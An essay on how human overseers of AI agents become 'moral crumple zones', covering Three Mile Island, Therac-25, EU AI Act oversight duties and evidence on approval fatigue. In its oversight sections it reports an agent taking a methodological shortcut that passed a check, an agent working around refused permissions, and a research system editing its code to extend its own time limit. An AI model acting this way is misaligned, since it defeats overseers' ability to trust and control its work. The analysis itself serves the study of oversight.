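# Human overseers of AI agents as moral crumple zones: who is blamed when supervision fails

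## What is a moral crumple zone?

A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for the failure of an automated system over which they had limited control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish first circulated the idea in 2016 and set it out in full in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). It grew out of her research with her colleague Tim Hwang on lawsuits over aircraft autopilots. They found that responsibility stayed with the pilot even as machines took over more of the flying, as she explained in Slate's *Letting Autopilot Off the Hook* (2016).

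The name comes from car design. The front of a modern car crumples in a collision, absorbing the force so that the driver is more likely to survive. In an automated system, the human operator can end up protecting the technology instead, taking the moral and legal blame for a failure while the technology still appears sound. Elish's definition covers this whether it is intended or accidental.

Elish wrote about a power station, an airliner and self-driving cars. The same worry now applies to AI agents, AI systems that receive a goal, plan the steps and carry them out through software tools. Suppose a property-management firm uses an agent to pay its clients' bills. The agent reads the invoices, matches them to orders, looks up bank details and prepares the transfers, and a finance clerk must click "approve" before any money moves. The company that built the agent is its designer. The firm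 is the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the agent in its own work. The clerk is the designated overseer, the person assigned by a law, a regulator or an employer to monitor an AI system and intervene.

One afternoon the agent takes new bank details from a forged email. The clerk has three hundred payments to check, sees the same green tick beside this one as beside all the others, and approves it. A client's $100,000 goes to a fraudster. The firm's records will contain the clerk's name and the exact time of the click, but they are much less likely to contain the designer's decision to let the agent accept bank details from an email, or the manager's decision that one person could check three hundred payments in a day.

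Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, call this pattern "Kick the Can". Organisations push difficult decisions onto operators and can then blame a bad outcome on misuse or a failure to follow procedure. In the paper's example, a medical chatbot recommends a drug the patient should not have, and people blame the nurse who failed to catch the mistake. The nurse, like the clerk, is hypothetical. Elish used documented accidents, which involved older machines.

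### Three Mile Island

Three Mile Island is a nuclear power station near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of its second reactor stopped. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, as they should have. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to release it. The valve should have closed once the pressure dropped, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

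The operators did not know this. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the indicator light in the control room showed only that a signal to close the valve had been sent, not whether the valve had closed. The vessel that held the reactor core also had no water-level gauge. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, a gauge had seemed unnecessary because the vessel was always full in normal operation. The operators judged the level from a different tank, the pressurizer. Its reading was high, and they had learned to worry about overfilling the system, so when the emergency cooling pumps started automatically, they cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Water no longer covered much of the core, which overheated and partly melted.

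The President's Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, despite the stuck valve, if the operators had left the pumps running. Within two weeks of the accident, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The Associated Press ran "Human Error Cited in 3-Mile Accident", over a story that mentioned only at the end that the control room was hard to use. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but objects that the headlines left out nearly everyone else whose decisions had shaped those mistakes.

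More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages of the accident, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. Some of the indicators they needed were on the back of the control panel. The printer that logged alarms fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed. Before the accident, the firm that designed the plant had recognised the danger of too many alarms but never resolved it. In 1978 a control room operator had complained to his superiors about the room, and the utility took no corrective action. Elish adds that a pipe involved in the first breakdown had been causing problems for weeks, and that managers had chosen to keep the reactor running.

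Several people had predicted the operators' error at Three Mile Island. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at another plant, Davis-Besse, and the operators there also interfered wrongly with the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at 9 per cent power and nothing serious followed. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the supplier of both reactors, warned in a memorandum that the same mistake at full power could expose the core, and urged the company to send operators clear instructions. An official at the NRC and an engineer at another utility raised much the same problem, but none of these warnings reached the plants as an instruction.

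The President's Commission therefore rejected "operator error" as the fundamental cause. It traced the poor training, the confusing procedures and the bad control room to the utility, its suppliers and the federal regulator, and judged that an accident of this kind was bound to happen eventually. In *Three Mile Island*, the GAO, Congress's auditor, reviewed eight investigations and found that most pointed to a combination of equipment, training, design and procedures.

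This complicates Elish's example somewhat. On the whole, the experts did not leave the blame with the operators. Her evidence that the public did consists of headlines, a television documentary made twenty years later, and the Commission's statement in its own report that only "human failures" had turned a minor incident into a major one. This evidence shows that the story about the operators spread early and lasted, but not how many people believed it. The argument over money was between companies. The plant's owner sued Babcock & Wilcox for $4 billion and settled for rebates of up to $37 million on future purchases, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Three Mile Island suit resolved out of court* (1983).

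### The Therac-25

Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had fitted an earlier model with hardware that stopped a dangerous beam from switching on, but left much of that job to software in the Therac-25. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened, using lawsuits and government files.

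They could learn most about a clinic in Tyler, Texas. In March 1986 an experienced operator there typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron beam, noticed, and corrected it within seconds. Because she did this so quickly, one part of the software had already finished reading the settings and did not register the change, while another part acted on it, so the machine could end up with components set for two different treatments. The screen showed "beam ready". She started the beam, and the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which the clinic's manual did not explain. The dose display showed 6 units instead of the 202 she had asked for. It looked as if the patient had received almost nothing, so she pressed the key to proceed, as operators routinely did.

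Later simulations indicated that the patient had received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180. He died five months after the overdose. The operator could not see or hear him from her console because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken that day. Her instructors had told her that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible, and an AECL engineer who came to inspect it reportedly said the same. According to Leveson and Turner, after a second fatal overdose three weeks after the first, the clinic's physicist worked with her and found that fast typing triggered the fault.

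Blame went mostly to the machine and its maker, AECL, and nobody made the operator the focus. The US Food and Drug Administration declared the Therac-25 defective, and a New York Times headline in June 1986 used the phrase "Computer Mistake". The first injured patient did sue the hospital along with AECL, and settled out of court. Leveson and Turner think "software error" is nearly as useless an explanation as "human error", since it leaves out the engineering practices and neglected warnings behind the bug. They also argue that a company cannot leave operators to check a machine's work unless it gives them some means of detecting errors.

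From the contrast Elish draws several conditions. She expects moral crumple zones to form in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident, when press coverage does most to fix people's sense of who was responsible. The Therac-25 injuries came to light slowly, and by the time the press reported them, inquiries had already pointed to the manufacturer. (Elish puts the delay at nearly two years. The headline she cites appeared about one year after the first overdose, which weakens the point a little without removing it.)

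It also matters what the operator could know and do. At Tyler, the operator's only sign of an overdose was the patient's distress. At Three Mile Island, the operators could see that something was wrong but lacked the information or the authority to fix it, and a person in that position is easy to fault afterwards. Elish also thinks it matters whether the machine did what its makers intended. The Therac-25 did not, but she describes Three Mile Island as a system that performed as designed and attributes the failure to its design and maintenance. Her description doesn't fit the plant's jammed valve well, but it does fit the emergency pumps, which started as intended before the operators throttled them.

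These conditions are informed guesses. The Therac-25 and Three Mile Island cases differ on all of them, so comparing the two cannot show which conditions lead to the operator being blamed. If the conditions are roughly right, though, the finance clerk is vulnerable to blame. The clerk's screen showed an unfamiliar account number to anyone who knew where to look, and the agent had done nothing its design ruled out.

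### Blame, liability and what an overseer stands to lose

Later users of the term sometimes forget that Elish studied how people perceive blame, mainly in the United States, and left legal liability aside. She suggests that these perceptions may influence formal decisions through press coverage and official accident reports, and that people who believe an accident was their own fault may never use their legal rights. Both suggestions are plausible, but she does not test them in her article, and newspaper headlines are poor evidence of what a court would do.

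She also means more than scapegoating, which usually requires someone to choose a scapegoat. A moral crumple zone can result from how people have set up a system and its rules. Her best example is the certification of autopilots. Under the American standards she describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If it hands over control in a storm and the crew then loses the aircraft, as happened on Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot has met its standard, and only the pilot can have malfunctioned. This can happen without any official or manufacturer wishing the pilot harm, because it results from what the regulator included in the system it certified.

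An overseer can suffer four kinds of consequences, each decided by different people. The clerk may lose their reputation, among colleagues or in the press, without any formal process. The employer may discipline them with a warning, a demotion or dismissal. The client who lost the money may sue for civil damages. The state or a professional body may also impose a penalty. Prosecutors, for instance, charged the safety driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and a nurse who misses a chatbot's error could lose their licence to practise. Evidence about one kind of consequence is not evidence about the other three. The Three Mile Island headlines, for example, are evidence about reputation but hardly at all about damages.

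A few legal concepts largely determine who owes civil damages. A person is negligent if they owe someone a duty of care and harm them by taking less care than a reasonable person would have taken in the same position. Vicarious liability makes an employer legally responsible for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. Product liability makes the maker of a defective product responsible for the harm it causes, often without proof of negligence. Under comparative fault, a court divides responsibility for a loss among several parties by percentage.

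Product liability would help the Therac-25 patients more than the clerk's client, because in many legal systems it covers injury and property damage but not purely financial loss. Suppose the client sues for negligence instead, and the court assigns 50 per cent of the fault to the designer, 40 per cent to the firm for giving one person too much to check, and 10 per cent to the clerk. The clerk's share of the $100,000 is $10,000, which the client can collect from the firm through vicarious liability. The clerk may then pay no damages but still be dismissed by the firm, which has to explain its own 40 per cent of the fault.

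## What must the person assigned to oversee an AI agent do by law?

The European Union's AI Act, probably the most detailed law on human oversight of AI, places no duty on the designated overseer. It requires the organisation that designs the system to make it one a person can oversee, and the organisation that deploys it to choose that person and equip them for the job. The overseer's own legal duties come mainly from their employment contract and national negligence law.

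The Act's oversight duties apply only to high-risk AI systems. These are, broadly, systems for listed sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and certain safety-related systems in regulated products. Paying invoices is not a listed use, so suppose the same property-management firm has a second agent that recruits caretakers. It reads applications, ranks the candidates and sends rejections, and a human resources officer oversees it. This agent is high-risk because recruitment is a listed use.

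The duties have not started yet. The EU had planned to apply them to the listed uses from August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, postponed them. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The EU postponed them because the technical standards for designers and the national bodies that would apply the rules were behind schedule. No regulator can have fined anyone under these duties so far, so any account of how they will work is an interpretation of the text.

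### What the designer must build

Article 14, in the European Commission's amended text, requires designers of high-risk systems (the Act calls them "providers") to build them so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that a designer could reasonably foresee. The overseer must be in a position to:

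- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

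The HR officer would need to know, for instance, that the agent handles career breaks badly, and would need to be able to see why it rejected a candidate and reverse the rejection. A ranked list of names with a "confirm" button would not be enough. The control room at Three Mile Island would also have fallen short, because its valve light misled the operators.

Two provisions weaken the duty. The designer must enable all this only "as appropriate and proportionate", so even the stop button is not guaranteed for every system. The designer may also build safeguards into the system, identify safeguards for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A designer could write in the instructions that a qualified person must check every rejection, and leave the firm to find and pay that person. A regulator might reject this as inadequate, since the measures must match the system's risks and autonomy.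 But the text leaves designers some room to turn a design problem into a staffing problem, a pattern Kroll and colleagues call "Kick the Can".

The Act sets a minimum number of overseers in one case, remote biometric identification (for example, by facial recognition cameras). The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum authorities if it would be disproportionate. Article 12 requires the system's logs to identify those people, so their names will be on record if a match turns out to be wrong.

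### What the deployer must provide

Article 26 sets out the duties of the firm that deploys the agent. The firm must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must use and monitor the agent according to the designer's instructions. If it has reason to think that the agent may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the regulator and the designer or distributor. After a serious incident, which can include a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, it must inform the designer immediately and then the regulator. It must also keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following their sector's governance rules.

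An overseer depends heavily on "authority" and "support", but the Act defines neither. An HR officer who needs a manager's permission to stop the agent arguably lacks authority. An officer with forty seconds for each application arguably lacks support, however good their training was. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, offer a reasonable way to fill this gap. Their framework, which draws on psychology, computer science and law, treats oversight as a deliberate activity that requires explicit assignment and training. They write that a person can intervene only if they understand when action is necessary and have enough control to take it. They include time and resources among the organisational conditions for oversight. They also warn that poor design can give overseers the responsibility to prevent harm without the agency to do so, which is close to Elish's idea.

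Gaube and colleagues also suggest often dividing the work. One person might correct individual outputs while developers look for patterns over weeks and compliance staff enforce the rules. Article 26 allows this but does not require it, and expressly leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when carrying out the designer's oversight measures. A firm could try to satisfy the article with one officer, but if that officer has no training, the firm rather than the officer has broken the law.

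### Who pays the fines

The amended Article 99, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, caps fines for breaching these duties at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, and since July for somewhat larger "small mid-caps", the cap is the lower of the two.

| Duty | Who owes it | Who faces a fine under Article 99 |
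|---|---|---|
| Design the system so that people can oversee it (Article 14) | Designer | Designer |
| Assign people with competence, training, authority and support (Article 26) | Deployer | Deployer |
| Monitor use, suspend it if there is a risk, report incidents (Article 26) | Deployer | Deployer |
| Support AI literacy among staff (Article 4) | Designer and deployer | Not among the listed breaches; member states may set penalties |
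| Watch the system and step in | Overseer, through their job | Nobody, unless the overseer is also the deployer |

Article 99 does not list Article 14 among the breaches that can be fined. Providers can still be fined for poor design under Article 16, which is on the list and requires them to ensure that their high-risk systems meet the Act's design requirements.

Article 99 also omits the individual overseer, and no other article covers them. It provides for penalties on "operators", meaning providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors, and on notified bodies, the organisations that assess whether products conform to the rules. Two other articles provide for penalties on EU institutions and the makers of general-purpose models. An employee who oversees an agent is none of these, so the Act does not penalise them for overseeing it badly.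 Self-employed people are a partial exception. Under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a deployer can be a "natural or legal person". A freelance recruiter who runs a screening agent and checks its work is therefore both deployer and overseer, and a regulator could fine them as the deployer.

For employees the protection is real but narrow. The Act does not stop an employer from disciplining an overseer, a victim from suing one or a prosecutor from charging one. (Some victims will have a claim against the designer under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, and some financial rules do make named individuals answerable.)

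Article 99 may give a company a reason to blame its overseer. When setting a fine, a regulator must consider, where appropriate, whether the infringement was intentional or negligent, and how responsible the company was given the technical and organisational measures it had taken. A company can therefore argue for a smaller fine if it had a good training programme and a clear procedure, and its overseer ignored both. Regulators may reject that argument, and could treat the overseer's carelessness as evidence that the training was poor.

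### Which agents the duties leave out

The Act has no separate category for AI agents. The European Commission, in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act*, takes the view that the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models already cover them. An agent is high-risk if its intended purpose is, and a high degree of autonomy does not put it on the list. (Autonomy does matter for the underlying model, since it can help the Commission decide that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The extra duties then fall on the model's maker.)

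The list covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. Much of the work companies give to agents falls outside these areas. An agent that writes software, pays suppliers, answers customers or manages a database will normally not be high-risk, even though it can delete the database or send $100,000 to a fraudster. The European Commission cites an estimate, made when it first proposed the Act, that 85 per cent of AI systems would face no requirements under it. The estimate predates today's agents, so it is only a rough guide to them.

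Some agents avoid the high-risk label even though they work in a listed area, for example because they only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a human's assessment. A designer cannot get the same result by adding an overseer. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on classification, and Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) quotes a passage under which the label "low risk" cannot be given to a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". The law firm Slaughter and May's *A look at the Annex 1 and 3 EU AI Act guidelines* explains that classification depends on a system's purpose, which human involvement does not change, and that oversight is a requirement that applies after classification. If the Commission keeps this passage, a company will not be able to avoid the rules that would protect the overseer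 by hiring someone to click "approve".

Agents for general office work are harder to classify. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classifies a system as high-risk if its designer presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them. Read literally, this could make a general office agent high-risk even in a firm that uses it only to pay bills, and the firm would then have to give the finance clerk training, authority and support. It is unclear whether the Commission intends this, and the guidelines would not bind a court. The draft also covers firms that change an agent's purpose. If the property-management firm began using its bill-paying agent to score tenants' creditworthiness, the firm could become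 the provider of a high-risk system and take on the designer's duties as well as its own.

The Act also leaves AI safety systems in cars and aircraft largely to those industries' own rules, so Articles 14 and 26 do not apply to them directly. It exempts military systems and people who use AI for purely private purposes. Most systems that were on the market before a cut-off date are exempt until their design changes significantly.

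For the clerk, the relevant duty is probably Article 4, on AI literacy, which applies to AI systems generally. Companies used to have to do their best to ensure that staff who work with AI were sufficiently AI-literate. Since July they need only take measures to support AI literacy, a change the EU justified partly by the burden on smaller companies. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) interprets the new wording as requiring no specific outcome, so a firm would document its training without certifying that anyone is competent. It adds that deployers of high-risk systems keep their stricter duties.

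### Does Article 14 fit agents at all?

Official guidance does not yet explain how to oversee an agent. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary, and its draft guidelines cover only classification. Separate guidelines on the high-risk duties are still to come.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. If that is right, the designer should keep such an agent off the market, and assigning someone to oversee it would not make it lawful.

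Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that laws such as Article 14 rely on models of oversight in which a system reaches identifiable points where a person can step in. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. She loses the benefit of the agent if she has to approve each email, but if she reviews only the overall pattern, she may notice a breach of confidence only after it has happened. They propose that she set the agent's rules, limits and conditions for calling her in before it starts. After the run, she would inspect the records and revise the rules for the next one.

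Baum and colleagues think that writing rules for an agent in advance arguably satisfies Article 14. The article requires that people be able to oversee a system while it is in use, but they argue that giving an agent its task and limits is already part of running it, and that the rules themselves specify when a person must intervene live. A regulator could accept that, particularly as Article 14 ties oversight measures to a system's autonomy. After an accident, overseers would then have to answer for whether they had written adequate rules, and fewer people are qualified to do that than to click "approve" on an agent's actions.

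### Whose duty is it to counter automation bias?

An overseer who has every power listed in Article 14 may still not use them. An HR officer who has agreed with the agent's last two hundred rankings will probably agree with the next one. Article 14 mentions this tendency, automation bias, by name. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) consider it novel for a regulatory law to name a specific cognitive bias without further explanation.

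The Act requires the designer to supply the system in a way that enables overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier object that the causes of the bias do not match the way the law divides responsibility between designers and deployers. The finance clerk's case shows the difficulty, even though the clerk's agent is not high-risk. The designer chose the identical green ticks and the firm set the clerk's workload, and either choice could make the clerk less careful. Yet the only explicit duty about automation bias falls on the designer. Article 26 requires training and support from the deployer but does not mention the bias.

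They also think the awareness duty will be hard to enforce, because a regulator would struggle to prove that automation bias had occurred. This would be harder with a hiring decision than with a forged invoice, where the right decision is clear afterwards. Nobody knows how the rejected candidate would have done in the job, so it may be impossible to tell whether the officer was wrong to agree with the agent, let alone why they agreed.

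As written, the Act requires the designer to make it possible for overseers to be aware of automation bias, and the deployer to train and support its staff. It does not require overseers to resist the bias, or anyone else to ensure that they do. In practice, the awareness requirement could still count against overseers. Suppose the clerk completed a training module on automation bias in May and approved the forged bank details in June. The firm could use the training certificate to help show that it had done its part, and the clerk would look careless for having made the mistake after the training.

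Article 14 could be read more strictly. It requires that people can oversee the system effectively, and a screen that leads most people to agree uncritically arguably fails that requirement, whatever warnings come with it. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards supporting the Act should refer to the latest research on automation bias and on how people interact with AI, which would give regulators firmer criteria to apply. The delay to the high-risk rules leaves some time to add this reference. They also ask whether the law should regulate automation bias as a risk in its own right.

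### Singapore's guidance for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published guidance specifically for agents, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and carries no fines, although organisations remain responsible under ordinary law for what their agents do. It is not limited to a list of sensitive uses, so a company could apply it to the clerk's payment agent today.

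Under the framework, an organisation should first limit what the agent can do, for instance by restricting its tools and access to data. It should then decide when a person must approve the agent's actions, especially those that are high-stakes or hard to reverse, which would include a $100,000 payment. It should train the people who give approval and check whether their oversight is working. It should also settle in advance who is responsible for what, among its own teams and with outside suppliers.

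The framework's advice to check the overseers' work goes further than the awareness that Article 14 requires. A firm could test the clerk by adding a few forged invoices to the queue, and might discover, before losing any money, that nobody catches them at three hundred invoices a day. But a firm can ignore the framework without breaking any law, and a dismissed overseer could at most cite it as evidence of good practice.

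### Protection from dismissal

EU law gives much stronger protection to people in a somewhat similar job. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, public authorities and companies that process personal data in certain sensitive ways must appoint a data protection officer, who advises the organisation and monitors whether it complies. Under Article 38, the organisation may not tell the officer how to carry out these tasks, or dismiss or penalise them for carrying them out. The officer reports to the highest level of management and must receive the resources the work requires. According to guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, the officer is not personally responsible if the organisation breaks the law.

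National law can go further. Germany allows an employer to dismiss a data protection officer only for just cause. The EU's Court of Justice accepted that rule in 2022, provided it does not undermine the GDPR's aims. The case concerned an officer whom the company Leistritz had dismissed during a reorganisation.

The AI Act has nothing comparable for overseers. The European Commission confirms that companies do not have to appoint an "AI officer". Article 26 does not forbid a firm from dismissing an overseer who stops the system too often. A dismissed overseer could argue that the firm never gave them real authority, and a regulator might then fine the firm, but that would not restore their job. The Act does extend the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of it, which would help an HR officer who told the regulator that they had received no training. It also lets member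 states adopt rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers, so a country could add protection from dismissal.

Extending the GDPR's ban on dismissing data protection officers for doing their job would help some overseers more than others. Data protection officers advise the people who make decisions, whereas overseers make decisions themselves, perhaps hundreds a day, and can make them carelessly. The ban would protect an HR officer who halted the recruitment agent and delayed the firm by a week. It would do less for the finance clerk, whom the firm would accuse of not doing the job. The clerk would have to show that the workload made proper checking impossible.

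## Can one person control an agent that acts faster than they can read?

One person can rarely control a fast agent by reading everything it does. The overseer has a better chance if someone first limits what the agent can do, and if the few decisions left to review are ones the overseer can judge.

The finance clerk who approved the forged bank details had one real power, which was to stop a payment by not clicking. Passi and Singh argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) that an overseer needs a good deal more than that. Their account, published by the research institute Data & Society, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. They set out four conditions for effective oversight:

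- knowledge: the overseer understands what the agent can do, how it works and where it tends to fail;
- observation: they can see and interpret its intermediate steps as well as its final output;
- control: they can direct it, for instance by restricting its tools and data or forbidding certain actions;
- intervention: they can pause, redirect, reverse or shut it down before errors build up.

Intervention is of little use without the other three. The clerk could intervene, but probably did not know that the agent accepted bank details from emails, saw nothing on the screen that marked the account number as new, and could not make the agent hold such payments. In the agents Passi and Singh have observed, builders mostly offer intervention and sometimes control. Passi and Singh attribute this partly to convenience, since a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the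 agent has done.

### Auditing, monitoring and steering

The simplest way to supervise an agent is to audit its work after it finishes. In one of the laboratory's tests, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly with a lot of tracking data to represent all the others. That fly happened to move at close to average speed, so the answer fell within the test's tolerance. The team discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps, and Passi and Singh report the verdict as "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

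An overseer who looked only at the answer would have approved it. With a different fly, the same shortcut could have produced a wrong answer that looked just as tidy. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) describes software developers taking a similar risk when they treat passed tests as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct. The laboratory caught its error because the purpose of the project was to examine how agents work. An overseer with a queue has less time, and an audit comes too late for a payment that has already left the bank. The auditor also can't just ask the agent to explain itself, because models' visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to how they reach their results.

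Live monitoring solves the problem of lateness, but the overseer then has to interpret the work while it is still changing. In another of the laboratory's tasks, the agent had to label the moments when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher had a quick check for this, a graph of the left and right front legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. The graph would expose a gross error at a glance. It would not expose a mix-up between Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one. That mistake moves every label by one video frame, and the legs on the graph still alternate. (The laboratory reviews its agents after each run, so the example illustrates what a live monitor would have to notice and does not test whether anyone would.)

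Refusing an agent's request may also fail to prevent what the overseer wanted to stop. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, describes an interviewee who refused several requests and watched the agent try another approach. The interviewee could not tell whether the agent still respected the boundary they had tried to set.

The third practice, steering, takes place before the run. The overseer restricts the agent's access, gives it a budget, requires approval for certain actions and explains the task. This is difficult because the overseer has to foresee what will go wrong. The laboratory's scientists argued about how much of their method to write into the agent's instructions. The agent filled any gaps with its own assumptions, but overly detailed instructions meant the scientists had done most of the thinking for it. An employer faces much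 the same choice, since an agent that needs every step spelled out saves little work.

Steering also fails if the agent can change its own limits. In 2024, the company Sakana AI tested a system that automated scientific research, and set a time limit for its experiments. Passi and Singh recount that when experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit.

### How long checking takes

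Researchers asked Magentic-One, a team of five cooperating agents, which two American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and Passi and Singh put the log at 7,230 words. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, the log takes about 30 minutes to read. Checking the answer against a list of birthplaces and a map would take extra time, though it might well be quicker than reading the log.

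When a person must approve each action, the time needed for review depends more on the number of actions than on the length of the log. Suppose a hypothetical agent takes 1,000 actions and a reviewer spends only 30 seconds on each. The review would take eight hours and twenty minutes without a break, which is a full working day.

By the same arithmetic, the clerk could check the three hundred payments in two and a half hours, at half a minute each. But half a minute is barely long enough to compare a payment with its invoice. To catch a forged change of bank details reliably, someone has to phone the supplier on a number the firm already had. If each call takes five minutes, three hundred calls take 25 hours. So whether the clerk had enough time depends on what the firm meant by checking, which it may never have written down.

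### What supervision does to the supervisor

Long before AI agents, researchers who studied how people work with machines found that people are poor at watching reliable ones. In a classic paper on automated industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) wrote that automation leaves the operator two main jobs, monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. She concluded from studies of vigilance that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Taking over requires skills that deteriorate without use. Bainbridge called these problems the ironies of automation. Designers automate a task because they think people are unreliable, then rely on those people, now out of practice, for whatever the machine cannot handle.

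Later evidence broadly fits this pattern. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, the lawyer Nanda Min Htin cites the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, whose pilots failed to monitor the engine instruments for several minutes after the automatic throttle malfunctioned. As an example of automation bias, Htin describes a 2016 experiment in which every participant in a simulated fire followed a guide robot instead of a clearly marked safe route, even though the robot had malfunctioned earlier.

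The closest evidence on skill loss comes from medicine. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) discusses a 2025 study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, by Budzyń and colleagues. After clinics introduced AI to help detect growths, doctors detected them less often in the procedures they still did without it. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have changed at the same time.

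In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this research to agents and conclude that overseeing them degrades the overseer. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which a company trains an agent on its users' approvals, tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, and the agent learns to produce confident summaries that discourage checking.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent's user is expected to authorise steps in a plan already under way. The distinction is fair, but some of their evidence on agents comes from users' own accounts, and the older research does not fully apply to agents. Bainbridge's half-hour limit applies to displays on which almost nothing happens. Someone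 approving an agent's requests may have something to click every minute, and the greater danger is probably that clicking becomes a habit.

### What reviewers approve and what they miss

Most of the data on how people supervise agents come from programming. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, approve 97 per cent of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they engage more with a decision about the whole task than with a single command. About 62 per cent of users have at some point bypassed the permission checks or told the agent to stop asking before it runs commands.

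According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run about 20 per cent of sessions without approving any actions themselves, and that share rises with experience. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so some of them may have switched from approving each step to watching the agent work.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Sixty-nine per cent agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with the code agents produce, and 64 per cent said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully review most or all of the code, 61 per cent said the same about approving actions. Careful code review does not make up for approving actions this way, because an agent can delete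 data or read a password without leaving any trace in the code.

A survey by Wu and colleagues bears on the AI Act's requirement that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Of the developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents, 70 per cent said they approved actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who did not. The difference persisted after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions without close review. The survey relies on self-reports and measures awareness of incidents rather than of one's own bias, but it gives little reason to think that telling overseers about the risk is enough.

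Unread approvals contribute to real damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents causing problems with users' files and finds that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had allowed actions without prompts. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for instance showing a short command to run a script but not what the script would do.

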